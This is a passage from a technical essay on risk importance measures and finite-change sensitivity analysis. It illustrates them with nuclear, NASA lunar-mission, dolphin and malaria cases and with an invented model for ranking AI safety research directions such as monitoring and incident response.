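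risk achievement worth ≈ 1 + Fussell-Vesely importance × (1/p − 1)

The formula is exact in the AI example if fractional contribution replaces the cut-set measure. For the monitors it gives 1 + 0.79 × (2 − 1) = 1.79. The earlier view is correct only in that one score doesn't determine the other without p. The monitors and the response team have the same fractional contribution but different risk achievement worths, because their failure probabilities differ. But an analyst needs p to calculate either score, and once p and one score are known, the other adds no information.

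Engineers nevertheless often plot the two measures on separate axes, as though a part could score high or low on each independently. K. N. Fleming listed this among many unresolved problems in the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003). Another problem is that some software discards very improbable cut sets to save time. A highly reliable part may appear only in such cut sets, so the program can understate its risk achievement worth by discarding the combinations that would matter if the part failed.

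In *Reservations on "ASME Risk-Based Inservice Inspection and Testing"* (1998), Vesely himself criticised the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for using Fussell-Vesely importance to decide which parts mattered. He argued that the method could miss important contributors to risk and lead to unsafe conclusions, so he wanted engineers to combine importance measures with established safety principles.

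### A pump line that becomes safer

Laitonen and Niemelä give the clearest example of how these scores can mislead. Their system starts as a pipe with one valve and one pump, and it fails if any of the three fails. Engineers then install a second valve and a more reliable second pump alongside the originals, so water can take either path. All the water must still pass through the shared pipe.

| Part | Failure probability | Fussell-Vesely importance before | Fussell-Vesely importance after |
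|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pipe | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Original valve | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Original pump | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| New valve | 0.0001 | – | 0.05 |
| New pump | 0.001 | – | 0.48 |

The probability that the whole system fails drops from 0.0101 to 0.0000211, a nearly five-hundredfold improvement. The pipe is unchanged, yet its Fussell-Vesely importance rises from about 0.001 to 0.47, and its risk achievement worth from 99 to about 47,000. A perfect pipe would lower the system's failure probability by 0.00001 both before and after the upgrade. The pipe's scores rise only because both measures divide by the total risk, which has fallen.

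Further improvements also have odd effects. Laitonen and Niemelä next make the pipe ten times more reliable, which raises the scores of all the other parts. When they then make the new pump ten times more reliable, it moves from the medium-risk category to the high-risk one under one set of cut-offs they try.

The pipe's new score is correct, because the pipe now accounts for nearly half of the remaining risk and deserves about as much attention as either pump. At any given moment, every part's score is divided by the same R, so the division doesn't change how a funder would rank the parts. Problems arise when a funder compares scores over time or against a fixed cut-off while R changes.

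An organisation that reviews its research portfolio every few years might be tempted by both. If detection research cut d to 0.2, the fractional contribution of uncovered routes would rise from 0.17 to 0.37, but the benefit of closing them all would rise only from 0.008 to 0.0092. A reviewer who looked only at the fractional contributions might conclude that the problem of uncovered routes had doubled.

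The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that some plant operators used Top Event Prevention Analysis instead of importance measures. Youngblood (1998) compares the two approaches in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*. Top Event Prevention Analysis looks for combinations of working parts that are enough to prevent the top event. In the AI example, one such combination would be working monitors and no uncovered route. The committee thought this approach might be good for defence in depth.

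It favored calculating how each option would change the frequency of core damage. It accepted importance measures as a substitute where that calculation is difficult, for example when nobody has worked out how much less reliable a valve becomes with less testing. Even then, it called for showing the expert panel how using a different method would affect core damage. The federal rule also requires evaluations of the change in risk. Before a plant relaxes its treatment of low-significance parts, the operator must have reasonable confidence that any resulting increase in the frequency of core damage will be small.

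## Ranking by the change expected: finite-change importance measures

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was asking for a ranking by expected change when it requested a calculation of how each option would change the frequency of core damage. To produce this ranking, the analyst scores each parameter by the change in risk that its actual shift would cause, whatever the size of the shift. Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Importance measures with finite changes*, point out that the usual measures cover either small changes, as slopes do, or drastic ones, as risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth do. Most research probably produces a change between these extremes, such as cutting a failure probability from 0.5 to 0.2. Engineers call a change of definite size like this a finite change.

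### One parameter at a time

The simplest finite-change measure takes two runs of the risk model. The analyst calculates R with the present values, moves one parameter to the value expected after the research, calculates R again and subtracts. Rausand's credible improvement potential is this difference for a single component. When only one basic event changes, the difference equals the slope multiplied by the shift, so ranking by expected change is the same as ranking by slope after weighting each slope by the size of its shift.

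Analysts often present such differences as a tornado diagram. They set each parameter to a low value and then a high one, keeping the others at their present values, and draw the resulting changes in R as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. Borgonovo and Smith trace the format to a 1988 article by the decision analyst Ronald Howard. The diagram is easy to produce and managers can read it at a glance, but it doesn't show the effect of changing several parameters at once.

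That assumption is reasonable for a funder who will support one project while the rest of the field doesn't change, but it fits poorly for anyone planning a portfolio or for a funder who expects other people's research to succeed too.

### Several parameters at once

The model of one hazard and one barrier, which earlier showed the trouble with units, is small enough to work through in full. The hazard arises h = 0.1 times a year and the barrier fails with probability p = 0.1, so the risk is hp = 0.01 accidents a year. Suppose that both get worse, with h rising by 0.07 and p by 0.08. The new risk is 0.17 × 0.18 = 0.0306, an increase of 0.0206. Multiplying out the brackets shows where the increase comes from:

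(h + Δh)(p + Δp) − hp = pΔh + hΔp + ΔhΔp

- The extra hazards would add pΔh = 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007 even if the barrier were as good as before.
- The weaker barrier would add hΔp = 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 even if hazards were no more frequent.
- The remaining ΔhΔp = 0.07 × 0.08 = 0.0056 comes from extra hazards that get through because the barrier is weaker.

A tornado diagram would show the individual effects, 0.007 and 0.008, but not the interaction of 0.0056. The interaction exists only because both parameters changed, and it accounts for more than a quarter of the increase.

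The same bookkeeping works for any multilinear risk model:

ΔR = Σ BᵢΔᵢ + Σ JᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ + Σ JᵢⱼₖΔᵢΔⱼΔₖ + …

The first sum runs over single parameters, the second over pairs, the third over triples, and so on. B is the Birnbaum importance. Jᵢⱼ, the joint importance of a pair, is the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as the other changes. The series is exact and finite because no product in the formula for R contains the same probability twice, so the longest possible term contains every parameter once. For most functions, a series of this kind is an approximation that improves with more terms.

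A funder can use the sign of J to judge whether lowering two parameters together brings more or less than the sum of the separate benefits. In the AI example, J is 0.19 for d and r, which share a cut set and back each other up. If research lowers both, the pair term is positive and cancels part of the benefit. For d and s, which belong to different routes to catastrophe, J is −0.08. Lowering both brings slightly more than the two separate benefits, since closing one route reduces risk more when the other is less likely to lead to catastrophe. Halving d and s together lowers R by 0.0235, compared with 0.023 for the sum of the separate reductions. The effect is small here because s can't fall much further.

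### Individual, interaction and total order importance

A model with n parameters can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms in its expansion. That is 15 for the AI example and more than a million for twenty parameters, far too many to read. Borgonovo and Smith reduce them to three numbers per parameter:

- The individual effect is the change in R when only this parameter moves.
- The total effect is the sum of all the terms in which this parameter appears, alone or with others.
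- The interaction effect is the total effect minus the individual effect.

Dividing each by the whole change ΔR gives the individual, interaction and total order importance. The results for the hazard and the barrier follow.

| Parameter | Individual effect | Interaction effect | Total effect | Total order importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard frequency | 0.0070 | 0.0056 | 0.0126 | 0.61 |
| Barrier failure | 0.0080 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 | 0.66 |

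All the effects are in accidents per year, so the analyst can compare the effect of changing a frequency with that of changing a probability, which slopes don't allow. But the total order importances add up to 1.27 because the interaction is counted in full for both parameters, so they can't be used to divide up credit or a budget.

Calculating the total effect doesn't require the million terms. If a parameter stays where it was, its Δ is zero and every term containing it vanishes. So the analyst moves all the parameters, then moves all of them except one, and subtracts:

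total effect of i = R(all moved) − R(all moved except i)

For the hazard, that is 0.0306 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.0126, as in the table. The full set of scores takes one run with no parameters moved, one with all of them moved, n with only one moved and n with all but one moved. That makes 2n + 2 runs, or ten for the AI example. Borgonovo and Smith note that a tornado diagram takes about as many runs.

The subtraction also works for a group of parameters. To score a joint programme on monitors and response, an analyst holds both parameters back together and treats them as one. The method works for models that are not multilinear, too. Borgonovo (2010), in *Sensitivity Analysis with Finite Changes*, defines the effects directly as differences between runs and calls them finite change sensitivity indices, so the model needs no derivatives and its output can be discontinuous.

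Interactions matter little when all the shifts are small, because the product of two small numbers is much smaller than either. If the hazard and the barrier worsen by a hundredth of the amounts above, the interaction falls from 27 per cent of the increase to 0.4 per cent. The total order importances become 0.469 and 0.535, very close to the 7/15 and 8/15 from the differential importance measure. Borgonovo and Smith prove that the two measures always converge in a multilinear model as the shifts get smaller, so total order importance extends the differential importance measure to larger changes.

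### From pairs to every order

Engineers developed this measure in stages. Work in the 1990s defined joint importance for pairs of components, but it scored only their interaction, not the effect of each component by itself. The differential importance measure, introduced in 2001, covered individual effects but left out interactions. In *Accounting for components interactions in the differential importance measure*, Zio and Podofillini (2006) added the pair terms and found that this changed the ranking in certain cases. Do Van, Barros and Bérenguer extended the measure in 2008 to interactions of any order, leaving the analyst to choose the highest order to include.

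Borgonovo (2010), in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants*, made that choice unnecessary. The expansion of a reliability model has a finite number of terms, so the analyst can include all of them, and the subtraction above does so with little computation. The proof also covers components that fail together, if the inputs are conditional probabilities. Each score then applies to a failure in particular circumstances, such as the response failing after the monitors have missed the signs, so one component may have several scores.

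Borgonovo's worked example has three components that must all fail, with failure probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3. All three probabilities rise by the same amount.

| Rise in each probability | Share of ΔR from single terms | Total order, component 1 | Total order, component 2 | Total order, component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 97% | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
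| 0.5 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

For a rise of 0.001, the separate effects add up to nearly all of the change in risk. For a rise of 0.5, they add up to almost none of it, because the three failures have become likely to occur together. Component 2 still ranks first throughout, and component 3 last. When interactions are large, the separate effects are a bad guide to the size of the joint change, but the ranking of the components doesn't necessarily change.

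### The lunar-mission study

In a large model they can change it a great deal. Borgonovo and Smith tested the method on a risk model built for NASA, which covered a crewed lunar mission in eight phases from launch to landing back on Earth. The model had 150 fault trees and about 800 basic events, of which 393 remained after the software discarded the least probable cut sets. *Determining Interactions in PSA models*, a conference paper on the same work, describes the mission as hypothetical.

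The analysts gave every basic event a range that reflected the uncertainty about its probability, then raised all the probabilities. The 788 runs took a few seconds. The analysts counted an event's interactions as significant if they made up more than 10 per cent of its total effect. Interactions were significant for 342 of the 393 events, and the other 51 affected the risk more or less on their own.

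| Basic event | Individual importance | Total order importance |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.003 | 0.345 |
| 143 | 0.006 | 0.33 |
| 374 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

A tornado diagram would put event 374 at the top and event 152, whose individual share is 0.3 per cent, far down. Keeping event 374's probability from rising would prevent about 17 per cent of the increase in risk, while keeping event 152's probability from rising would prevent about 35 per cent.

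A hundredfold gap between the two scores can easily arise. In a cut set of two events, the individual effect of the first event is the rise in its probability multiplied by the old probability of the second, and its total effect is the same rise multiplied by the new probability of the second. If the second probability has grown a hundredfold, the first event's total effect is a hundred times its individual effect. Event 374 has no visible interactions, as you would expect of a failure that can end the mission on its own.

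The authors repeated the analysis for 15 systems, such as propulsion or electric power, each a group of basic events. With so few groups, they could calculate every interaction, which took 32,768 runs and about an hour. No interaction of more than two systems was significant. The interaction between systems 2 and 3 was larger than any other interaction or any system's individual effect. Total order importance was about 0.41 for system 2 and about 0.35 for system 3. Preventing either system from deteriorating would remove their interaction.

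This is good evidence that one-at-a-time scores can point to the wrong target in a realistic model, and that the error can be large, here a factor of two. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because all 393 probabilities rose together across their ranges of uncertainty, and a joint deterioration on that scale makes large interactions more likely. Outsiders also cannot judge whether event 152 is a sensible priority, since the paper identifies events and systems by number to protect confidential details and does not report the size of the change in risk.

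### How large a change has to be

A tornado diagram is sufficient if every change is small enough. To find out how small, Borgonovo and Smith widened the ranges in steps and recalculated the scores each time. They measured the width by the error factor, which for their type of distribution is the 95th percentile divided by the median. A factor of 1 means no uncertainty, and they tested factors from 1.001 to 12.

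Interactions passed the 10 per cent mark at an error factor of 1.01, where the top of a range is about 2 per cent above the bottom. For event 152, they dominated above an error factor of 1.7, where the top is about 2.9 times the bottom. Research that halves a failure probability makes a much larger change than the 2 per cent at which interactions passed the 10 per cent mark in that model.

The paper also converts the 1.01 into an average change in probability, 0.004, and suggests this as a rough limit below which managers could ignore interactions. That figure is doubtful because the printed conversion formula sets the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles equal to twice the error factor times the median. With an error factor of 1, the formula gives a distance of twice the median, when it should give zero. If the authors used the formula as printed, the real limit is about a hundred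 times lower. The limit also applies to only one lunar model, so an analyst with a different model would have to repeat the test.

### From increases to reductions

The lunar study examines increases in risk, whereas safeguard research is meant to reduce it. The expansion, the definitions and the shortcut hold for changes in either direction, but the balance the study found between individual effects and interactions does not carry over to decreases.

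Borgonovo and Smith prove that when every shift reverses, the terms with an odd number of parameters change sign and the terms with an even number keep theirs. A pair term contains the product of two shifts, so reversing both leaves its sign unchanged. If the hazard's frequency falls by 0.07 and the barrier's failure probability by 0.08, the risk drops from 0.01 to 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006.

| Parameter | Individual effect | Interaction effect | Total effect | Total order importance |
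|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard frequency | −0.0070 | +0.0056 | −0.0014 | 0.15 |
| Barrier failure | −0.0080 | +0.0056 | −0.0024 | 0.26 |

The individual benefits add up to 0.015 accidents a year, more than the original risk. The interaction corrects this by subtracting the benefit counted twice. It is the same size as before, but it now makes each improvement's total effect much smaller than its individual effect. Once the barrier fails only 2 per cent of the time, making hazards rarer reduces accidents only a little, just as halving r has less effect in the AI example once research has halved d.

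So when safeguards back each other up, interactions make them less valuable than they look. A funder who applied the lunar result to research on these safeguards would wrongly conclude that interactions make them more valuable.

The lunar scores can be read directly as reductions, though. Borgonovo and Rabitti (2023), in *Screening*, describe a mirroring effect, in which the individual effect of a move from one point to another has the same magnitude as the total effect of the move back. The shortcut formula implies this. The total effect of event 152 is the difference between R with everything at its high value and R with everything high except event 152. That is also the reduction in R an engineer would get by repairing event 152 alone after everything had deteriorated.

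When all 393 probabilities are at their high values, an engineer with the resources for one repair should choose event 152, which removes about 35 per cent of the added risk, over event 374, which removes about 17 per cent. If a large programme is going to restore all the events, however, event 374 is the more important one to include. Leaving it out would keep 17 per cent of the added risk, while leaving out event 152 would keep only 0.3 per cent. The model and the shift for each event are the same in both cases, and the order reverses only because the other repairs take place in the second.

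For a research funder, the individual effect is the value of a programme if no other programme succeeds, and the total effect is its value if all the others do. The actual value usually lies between the two. It is closer to the individual effect for a funder who supports a single neglected direction, and closer to the total effect for one who expects rapid progress everywhere.

### The objection that the shifts are guesses

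The lunar reversal supports the objection that a finite-change score depends on the analyst's assumptions about how far each parameter will move and which others will move with it. Two analysts with the same risk model can produce opposite rankings, and a funder can put a favourite programme first by assuming optimistic results for it.

Borgonovo's paper on finite changes considers a firm that recalculates how many items to order at a time after prices and other conditions have changed. The best order size falls from 807 to 611. Total effects attribute most of the fall to the fixed cost of placing an order and the price per item, but the differential importance measure ranks these only third and fourth, behind demand and the cost of capital. The rankings differ mainly because the price had risen by 30 per cent and the order cost had fallen by 23 per cent, while demand and the cost of capital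 had each risen by only about 7 per cent. Interactions are not the main reason, since the individual effects also put the order cost and the price well ahead.

The firm could use those figures because the changes had already happened. Borgonovo accepts that derivatives are the right tool when a decision maker knows the present values but not yet how they will change. A research funder is in that position and would have to use forecasts, whose reliability is a separate problem.

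But the other rankings also assume shifts, equal in percentage points for B and equal in proportion for fractional contribution, and both hold the other parameters fixed. An analyst who uses either score to choose research is therefore making an unstated and usually implausible forecast.

That reply is right about rankings but less right about the slopes themselves, which an analyst can calculate without a forecast. It makes sense to report the slopes and assumed shifts next to the finite-change scores, so that a reader who doubts a shift can substitute another.

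Since a full set of scores takes only 2n + 2 runs, the analyst can also repeat the calculation with cautious and optimistic shifts, and with different programmes succeeding. If one direction comes first every time, the funder doesn't need to decide which forecast is right. If the order changes, the analyst can see from the runs which forecast it depends on.

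## When the rankings disagree: unequal changes and curved responses

*A Hierarchy of Importance Indices* (Hwang, 2005) gives the usual advice for improving a system's reliability on a fixed budget, which is to work on the more important components first. In the AI example, an analyst who measures importance by slope would start with training methods and leave detection until last. That order can be wrong when the research directions change their probabilities by different amounts, when several directions succeed together, or when the risk is a curved function of the parameter that research improves. Multiplying each slope by the expected change corrects for the unequal amounts but not for the other two problems.

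### Unequal changes

Suppose one research programme in each direction would produce the changes below, and each programme costs the same. Like the rest of the example, these changes are invented.

| Research direction | Change in probability | Size of change | Slope | Fall in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (d) | 0.50 to 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.076 | 0.0228 |
| Incident response (r) | 0.40 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.0095 |
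| Closing uncovered routes (s) | 0.05 to 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.0064 |
| Training methods (m) | 0.20 to 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.240 | 0.0048 |

In each row, the other three probabilities stay fixed. The order is the reverse of the slope order, and curvature plays no part in this because R is linear in each probability. Detection comes first because a thirty-point change on a shallow slope lowers the risk more than a two-point change on a steep one.

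Fractional contribution is little better, because it also ranks training methods first, even though the training programme removes only a tenth of m and the detection programme removes three fifths of d.

A simple rule determines which of two directions is better. Direction i lowers R by BᵢΔᵢ and direction j lowers it by BⱼΔⱼ, where Δ is the size of the change. Rearranging the inequality BᵢΔᵢ > BⱼΔⱼ shows that i is better when

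Δᵢ ÷ Δⱼ > Bⱼ ÷ Bᵢ

For detection against training methods, that threshold is 3.2. The detection programme changes d fifteen times as much as the training programme changes m, so its benefit is almost five times as large. It would lose its advantage per dollar only if it cost about five times as much. Even if detection research cut d only to 0.43, it would still do slightly more good than the training programme.

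The lower places are less secure. Training methods would overtake uncovered routes if they lowered m by 2.7 points instead of 2, and incident response if they lowered it by about 4. To overtake detection, they would have to lower m by 9.5 points, nearly halving it. A funder can therefore be quite unsure about all four changes and still be confident that detection ranks first.

The structure of a fault tree makes reversals like this fairly likely. Within a single cut set, the slope for each event is the product of the other events' probabilities, so the rarest event has the steepest slope, but its probability also has the least room to fall. The upgraded pump line that Laitonen and Niemelä describe has a similar pattern across cut sets. The shared pipe has a slope of 1, about 900 times the slope of 0.0011 for the original pump, which now has a backup. But the pipe fails so rarely that halving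 its failure probability lowers the system's by only about 0.000005, about the same as halving the pump's.

Hellmich gives an example of a complete reversal in a system of three components that works if at least two of them work. Their probabilities of working are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives slopes of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.26. Covariance importance, which measures how closely the system's state follows the component's, multiplies each slope by p(1 − p) and ranks the components in the opposite order. This is only a mathematical illustration, because p(1 − p) does not forecast improvement, and two of the scores are almost tied at 0.0544 and 0.0546. Still, it shows that modest differences in weight, here between 0.09 and 0.21, can reverse a ranking by slope when the slopes are fairly close together.

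The ranking of the twenty nuclear events tended to reverse under a different rule for the changes, and groups of those events can swap places too. Borgonovo split them into an odd-numbered and an even-numbered group. The odd group has 58 per cent of the importance if all the probabilities change by the same proportion, but the even group has 51 per cent if they change by the same absolute amount. The even group's lead is too narrow to rely on, and the odd group came first under both rules when Borgonovo used importance scores from a less accurate method of solving the same fault trees.

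### A reversal in field data

Conservation biologists have argued about the same problem for decades, and they have field data. Their usual tool is elasticity, the percentage change in a population's growth rate when survival or reproduction changes by 1 per cent. *Reliability of Conservation Actions Based on Elasticity Analysis of Matrix Models* (Mills, Doak and Wisdom, 1999) uses an invented example and data on prairie chickens, desert tortoises and killer whales to look for ways managers' use of elasticity might conflict with its mathematical basis.

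Manlik, McDonald and colleagues (2016), in *The relative importance of reproduction and survival*, compared two populations of bottlenose dolphins in Western Australia. The Shark Bay population is large and apparently stable, while the one near Bunbury is smaller and, according to their simulations, will decline. When they changed every rate by the same proportion, adult survival had the largest effect, as other researchers had found for slow-breeding animals. When they changed each rate by as much as it had varied over time, reproduction mattered far more.

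About 41 per cent of Bunbury's adult females bred in a three-year period, with a standard deviation equal to a third of that figure. Adult survival over three years was 96 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 per cent of that figure. Proportionally, reproduction varied about 55 times as much as adult survival, so by the break-even rule, survival would need roughly 55 times the elasticity of reproduction to matter as much. In Shark Bay, survival has only about ten times the elasticity of reproduction, so reproduction matters more.

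Bunbury's adult survival also can't rise by more than about four points. Manlik and colleagues concluded that improving reproduction could feasibly reverse the forecast decline, but that improving survival would be ineffective. They contrast this with a rule of thumb from van de Kerk and colleagues, who analysed 27 kinds of carnivore. Van de Kerk and colleagues expected conservation of slow breeders to work better when it targets adult survival, because its elasticity is high.

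The dolphin study is better evidence than the invented examples because the sizes of its changes were based on observation rather than an analyst's guess. But natural variation is an imperfect guide to what an intervention can achieve, since a rate that has hardly changed in the past might change a lot under a new kind of management. The Bunbury figures also come from only three years of surveys.

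### Changes that happen together

The table of falls in R assumes that only one programme succeeds. If all four succeed, R drops to 0.18 × [1 − (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.01)] = 0.0125, a fall of 0.0355, which is less than the 0.0435 total of the four separate falls. The total order importance, which is the share of the fall that would be lost if one programme failed and the others succeeded, is 0.45 for detection, 0.19 for uncovered routes, 0.10 for incident response and 0.04 for training methods. Uncovered routes now rank above incident response, reversing their earlier order. Success in detection alone causes this swap once d falls below 0.36, because it lowers the slope for r and raises the slope for s. Detection still ranks first, whereas the leading event in Borgonovo and Smith's lunar-mission study lost first place when everything changed together.

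### Parameters that act through a curve

Errors can be much larger when research changes a parameter on which the probabilities of the basic events depend. Consider an AI agent that carries out 1,000 tasks, each of which fails independently with probability 0.01. The top event is at least one failure. All the tasks succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the top event is almost certain.

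If 1,000 independent tasks each fail with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and its slope is 1,000 × (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹. At p = 0.01 the slope is 0.044. Suppose research cuts p to 0.0001, a reduction of 0.0099. Multiplying the slope by this reduction gives a predicted drop of 0.0004 in the chance of at least one failure. That chance actually falls from nearly 1 to 0.095, a drop of about 0.90, which is roughly 2,000 times the prediction.

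| Failure probability per task | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99996 | 0.044 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 0.993 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.632 | 368 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 905 |

The risk is saturated at the top of the table, where ten failures are expected and one is enough to cause the top event. Halving the failure probability still leaves five expected failures, so it lowers the risk by less than 0.007. A tenfold cut lowers it by 0.37, and a second tenfold cut lowers it by another 0.54. Someone who judged this research by its early results would probably give up on it.

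Elasticity is not useful here, because a 1 per cent cut in p lowers the risk by only about 0.0004 per cent. Setting p to zero shows how much there is to gain, but only if the analyst makes all the tasks perfect at once. Making a single task perfect lowers the risk by less than one in a million.

Saturation can reverse a ranking even if the analyst has multiplied every slope by the right change. Suppose that harm also requires a clean-up to fail, which happens half the time. One programme would cut the probability of a failed clean-up to 0.4, and another would cut the failure probability per task to 0.0001. Multiplying slope by change gives a gain of 0.10 for the better clean-up and 0.0002 for the more reliable tasks, but the actual gains are 0.10 for the clean-up and 0.45 for the tasks.

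All of this depends on the failures being independent. If a single flaw made either every task fail or none, the chance of at least one failure would equal p. Cutting p from 0.01 to 0.0001 would then reduce that chance by 0.0099, as the slope predicts. Real tasks presumably fall between these two cases, so an analyst needs to know roughly how failures cluster before relying on the figure of 0.90.

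### Shared parameters and the chain rule

The risk is still linear in each task's failure probability. The curve comes from interactions among these probabilities, because research on the shared parameter changes all 1,000 of them at once.

The chain rule of calculus connects the two levels. If a parameter θ affects several probabilities, then

slope for θ = B₁ × (dp₁/dθ) + B₂ × (dp₂/dθ) + …

Each derivative dpᵢ/dθ is the rate at which one probability changes as θ changes. Each of the agent's tasks has a slope of 0.0000436, and the slopes of a thousand tasks add up to 0.0436. Borgonovo uses the same rule to score a component that appears in the risk model as several basic events. The sum is correct for very small changes in θ. It becomes inaccurate for larger ones because each B depends on the other probabilities, which are also changing, and because the derivatives themselves may change.

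When safeguards back each other up, the error has the opposite sign. Suppose harm occurs only if three independent checks all miss a problem, and each has the same miss rate, q = 0.5. The chance that all three miss is q³ = 0.125, and the slope is 3q² = 0.75. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the slope gives an estimated gain of 0.225, more than the entire risk. The true gain is 0.125 − 0.008 = 0.117. In general, the slope for a shared failure probability understates the gain from a large improvement if any one failure is enough to cause harm, and overstates it if all the failures must coincide.

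The slope ranking also depends on how much detail the analyst uses to describe the system. If the monitors in the AI example were three such checks, d would equal q³, and a d of 0.50 would mean a q of 0.79. By the chain rule, the slope for q is 0.076 × 3q² = 0.144. Detection then ranks above incident response, whose slope is 0.095, although the system hasn't changed. Cutting d to 0.20 means cutting q to 0.58. The slope for q implies that R would then fall by 0.030, but the actual fall is 0.0228, whichever parameter the analyst uses. This is a good reason to prefer the finite change, since the choice between d and q is only a matter of description.

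### Killing mosquitoes or preventing them

Malaria control is a real case where both curved responses and unequal changes matter. Brady, Godfray and colleagues (2016), in *Vectorial capacity and vector control*, trace much of today's policy to George Macdonald, whose mid-twentieth-century sensitivity analysis favoured killing adult mosquitoes. His argument concerned vectorial capacity, the number of potentially infectious bites that eventually result from all the mosquitoes biting one infectious person on one day.

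Halving the number of mosquitoes halves this quantity. Halving their lifespan reduces it much more, because a mosquito that dies early bites fewer people, lays fewer eggs and is less likely to survive until the parasite inside it has matured. Brady and colleagues put the elasticity for lifespan at about 4 when the parasite takes as long to mature as the average mosquito lives. An elasticity of 4 implies that halving the lifespan cuts transmission 16-fold, but their formula gives about 22-fold because the death rate also appears in an exponent. *Adult vector control, mosquito ecology and malaria transmission* explains that elasticity is valid only for small changes, and that for a parameter in an exponent it grows with the size of the change.

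The curve therefore strengthens Macdonald's case. To match a halving of adult lifespan, a programme that treats breeding sites would have to stop about 95 per cent of mosquitoes from emerging. Yet Brady and colleagues cite evidence that treating breeding sites reduces transmission about as much as bednets and indoor spraying do, at similar cost. On that evidence, a fourfold difference in elasticity makes little difference to what the programmes achieve for the same money.

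The effect of insecticides is also limited in some places. If a resistant species accounts for half of all transmission, insecticides can at most halve the total, however sensitive transmission is to the lifespan of the other species. The resistant species corresponds to the uncovered route in the AI example.

Brady and colleagues regard the older advice as highly successful at suppressing transmission, and they expect methods that kill adult mosquitoes to remain a large part of most campaigns, perhaps the largest. But they object to using sensitivity alone to decide what to add next, when bednets already cover the people who are easy to reach and the remaining mosquitoes resist the insecticide or bite outdoors.

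### When the slope ranking survives

The break-even rule also shows when slopes are enough to rank directions. If an analyst is confident that no direction will move its probability by more than, say, twice as much as any other, every pair whose slopes differ by more than a factor of two is in the right order. In the AI example, this would place training methods above incident response and detection, but leave the order of training methods and uncovered routes undecided, because their slopes differ by a factor of only 1.5. The full slope order is certain only if the changes differ by less than a factor of 1.25, the ratio between the slopes for r and d.

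Similar changes can preserve the ranking even when interactions are large, as they did in the system Borgonovo analysed, which fails only if all three of its components fail. The total effect of one component is its own change multiplied by the new failure probabilities of the other two. When the changes are equal, this product is largest for the component with the lowest failure probability, which also has the steepest slope. Adding the same amount to all three probabilities doesn't alter which is lowest, so equal changes never reorder the components in a system of this kind. They may do so in fault trees with cut sets of different sizes.

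When the response is curved, the slope is reliable as long as the change is too small for the curve to bend much. For the agent's 1,000 tasks, this means the expected number of failures must be well below one. At a failure probability of 0.0001, the slope gives an estimated gain of 0.0905 from eliminating failures, and the true gain is 0.0952. An analyst who doesn't know the curve's shape can run the risk model again with the parameter at its expected new value and compare the result with the slope's estimate.

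## How to count uncertain research results

The calculations so far assume that every research programme delivers its planned change, but real research is less dependable. A detection project might cut d from 0.50 to 0.20, or it might produce a tool that fails outside the laboratory and leaves d at 0.50. An analyst can allow for this by treating the change as a random quantity and ranking programmes by the expected fall in R, meaning the average over the possible results.

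When research changes only one probability, the fall in R is the slope times the change. If the slope is independent of whether the research succeeds, the expected fall is the expected slope times the mean change, so the spread of possible results doesn't matter. For example, research that is certain to lower d by 10 points and research with a one-in-three chance of lowering it by 30 points both reduce R by 0.0076 in expectation.

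The rule also covers research that could backfire. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of cutting d by 0.40, a 30 per cent chance of cutting it by 0.20, and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by 0.10 because operators come to trust a flawed tool. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, d stays the same. The mean cut is 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.13, so the expected fall in R is 0.13 × 0.076 = 0.0099.

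### Break-even odds

Suppose detection research lowers d by 0.30 if it succeeds and leaves d unchanged if it fails, while the other three programmes are certain to produce their changes. The expected fall from detection research is then 0.0228 times its chance of success. Dividing another programme's fall by 0.0228 gives the chance of success at which detection research has the same expected fall as that programme.

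| Rival programme | Fall in R | Break-even chance, one programme funded | Break-even chance, all four funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | 0.0095 | 42% | 42% |
| Closing uncovered routes | 0.0064 | 28% | 40% |
| Training methods | 0.0048 | 21% | 18% |

A funder with money for one programme should therefore choose detection if its chance of success is above 42 per cent. Below 28 per cent, detection ranks behind uncovered routes, and below 21 per cent it ranks last. The funder only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below each of these figures, not forecast it precisely.

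The last column is for a funder who pays for all four programmes and so scores each by its total effect. Closing uncovered routes is then a stronger rival to detection, as it was when all four programmes were certain to succeed. The threshold against incident response stays the same, because the overlap between detection and response lowers both scores by the same amount.

### When the mean is not enough

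Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, prove that putting the mean of every uncertain input into a multilinear model gives the correct mean risk under three conditions. Each probability must depend on its own parameter, learning one parameter must not change anyone's estimate of another, and the value entered must be the mean of the probability itself.

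The last condition is easy to break by accident. In one example, three components must all fail, and each failure probability is a curved function of a failure rate. With the rates fixed at their best estimates, the risk is 0.036. If the analyst instead treats the rates as uncertain, with those estimates as their means, the mean risk is 0.012.

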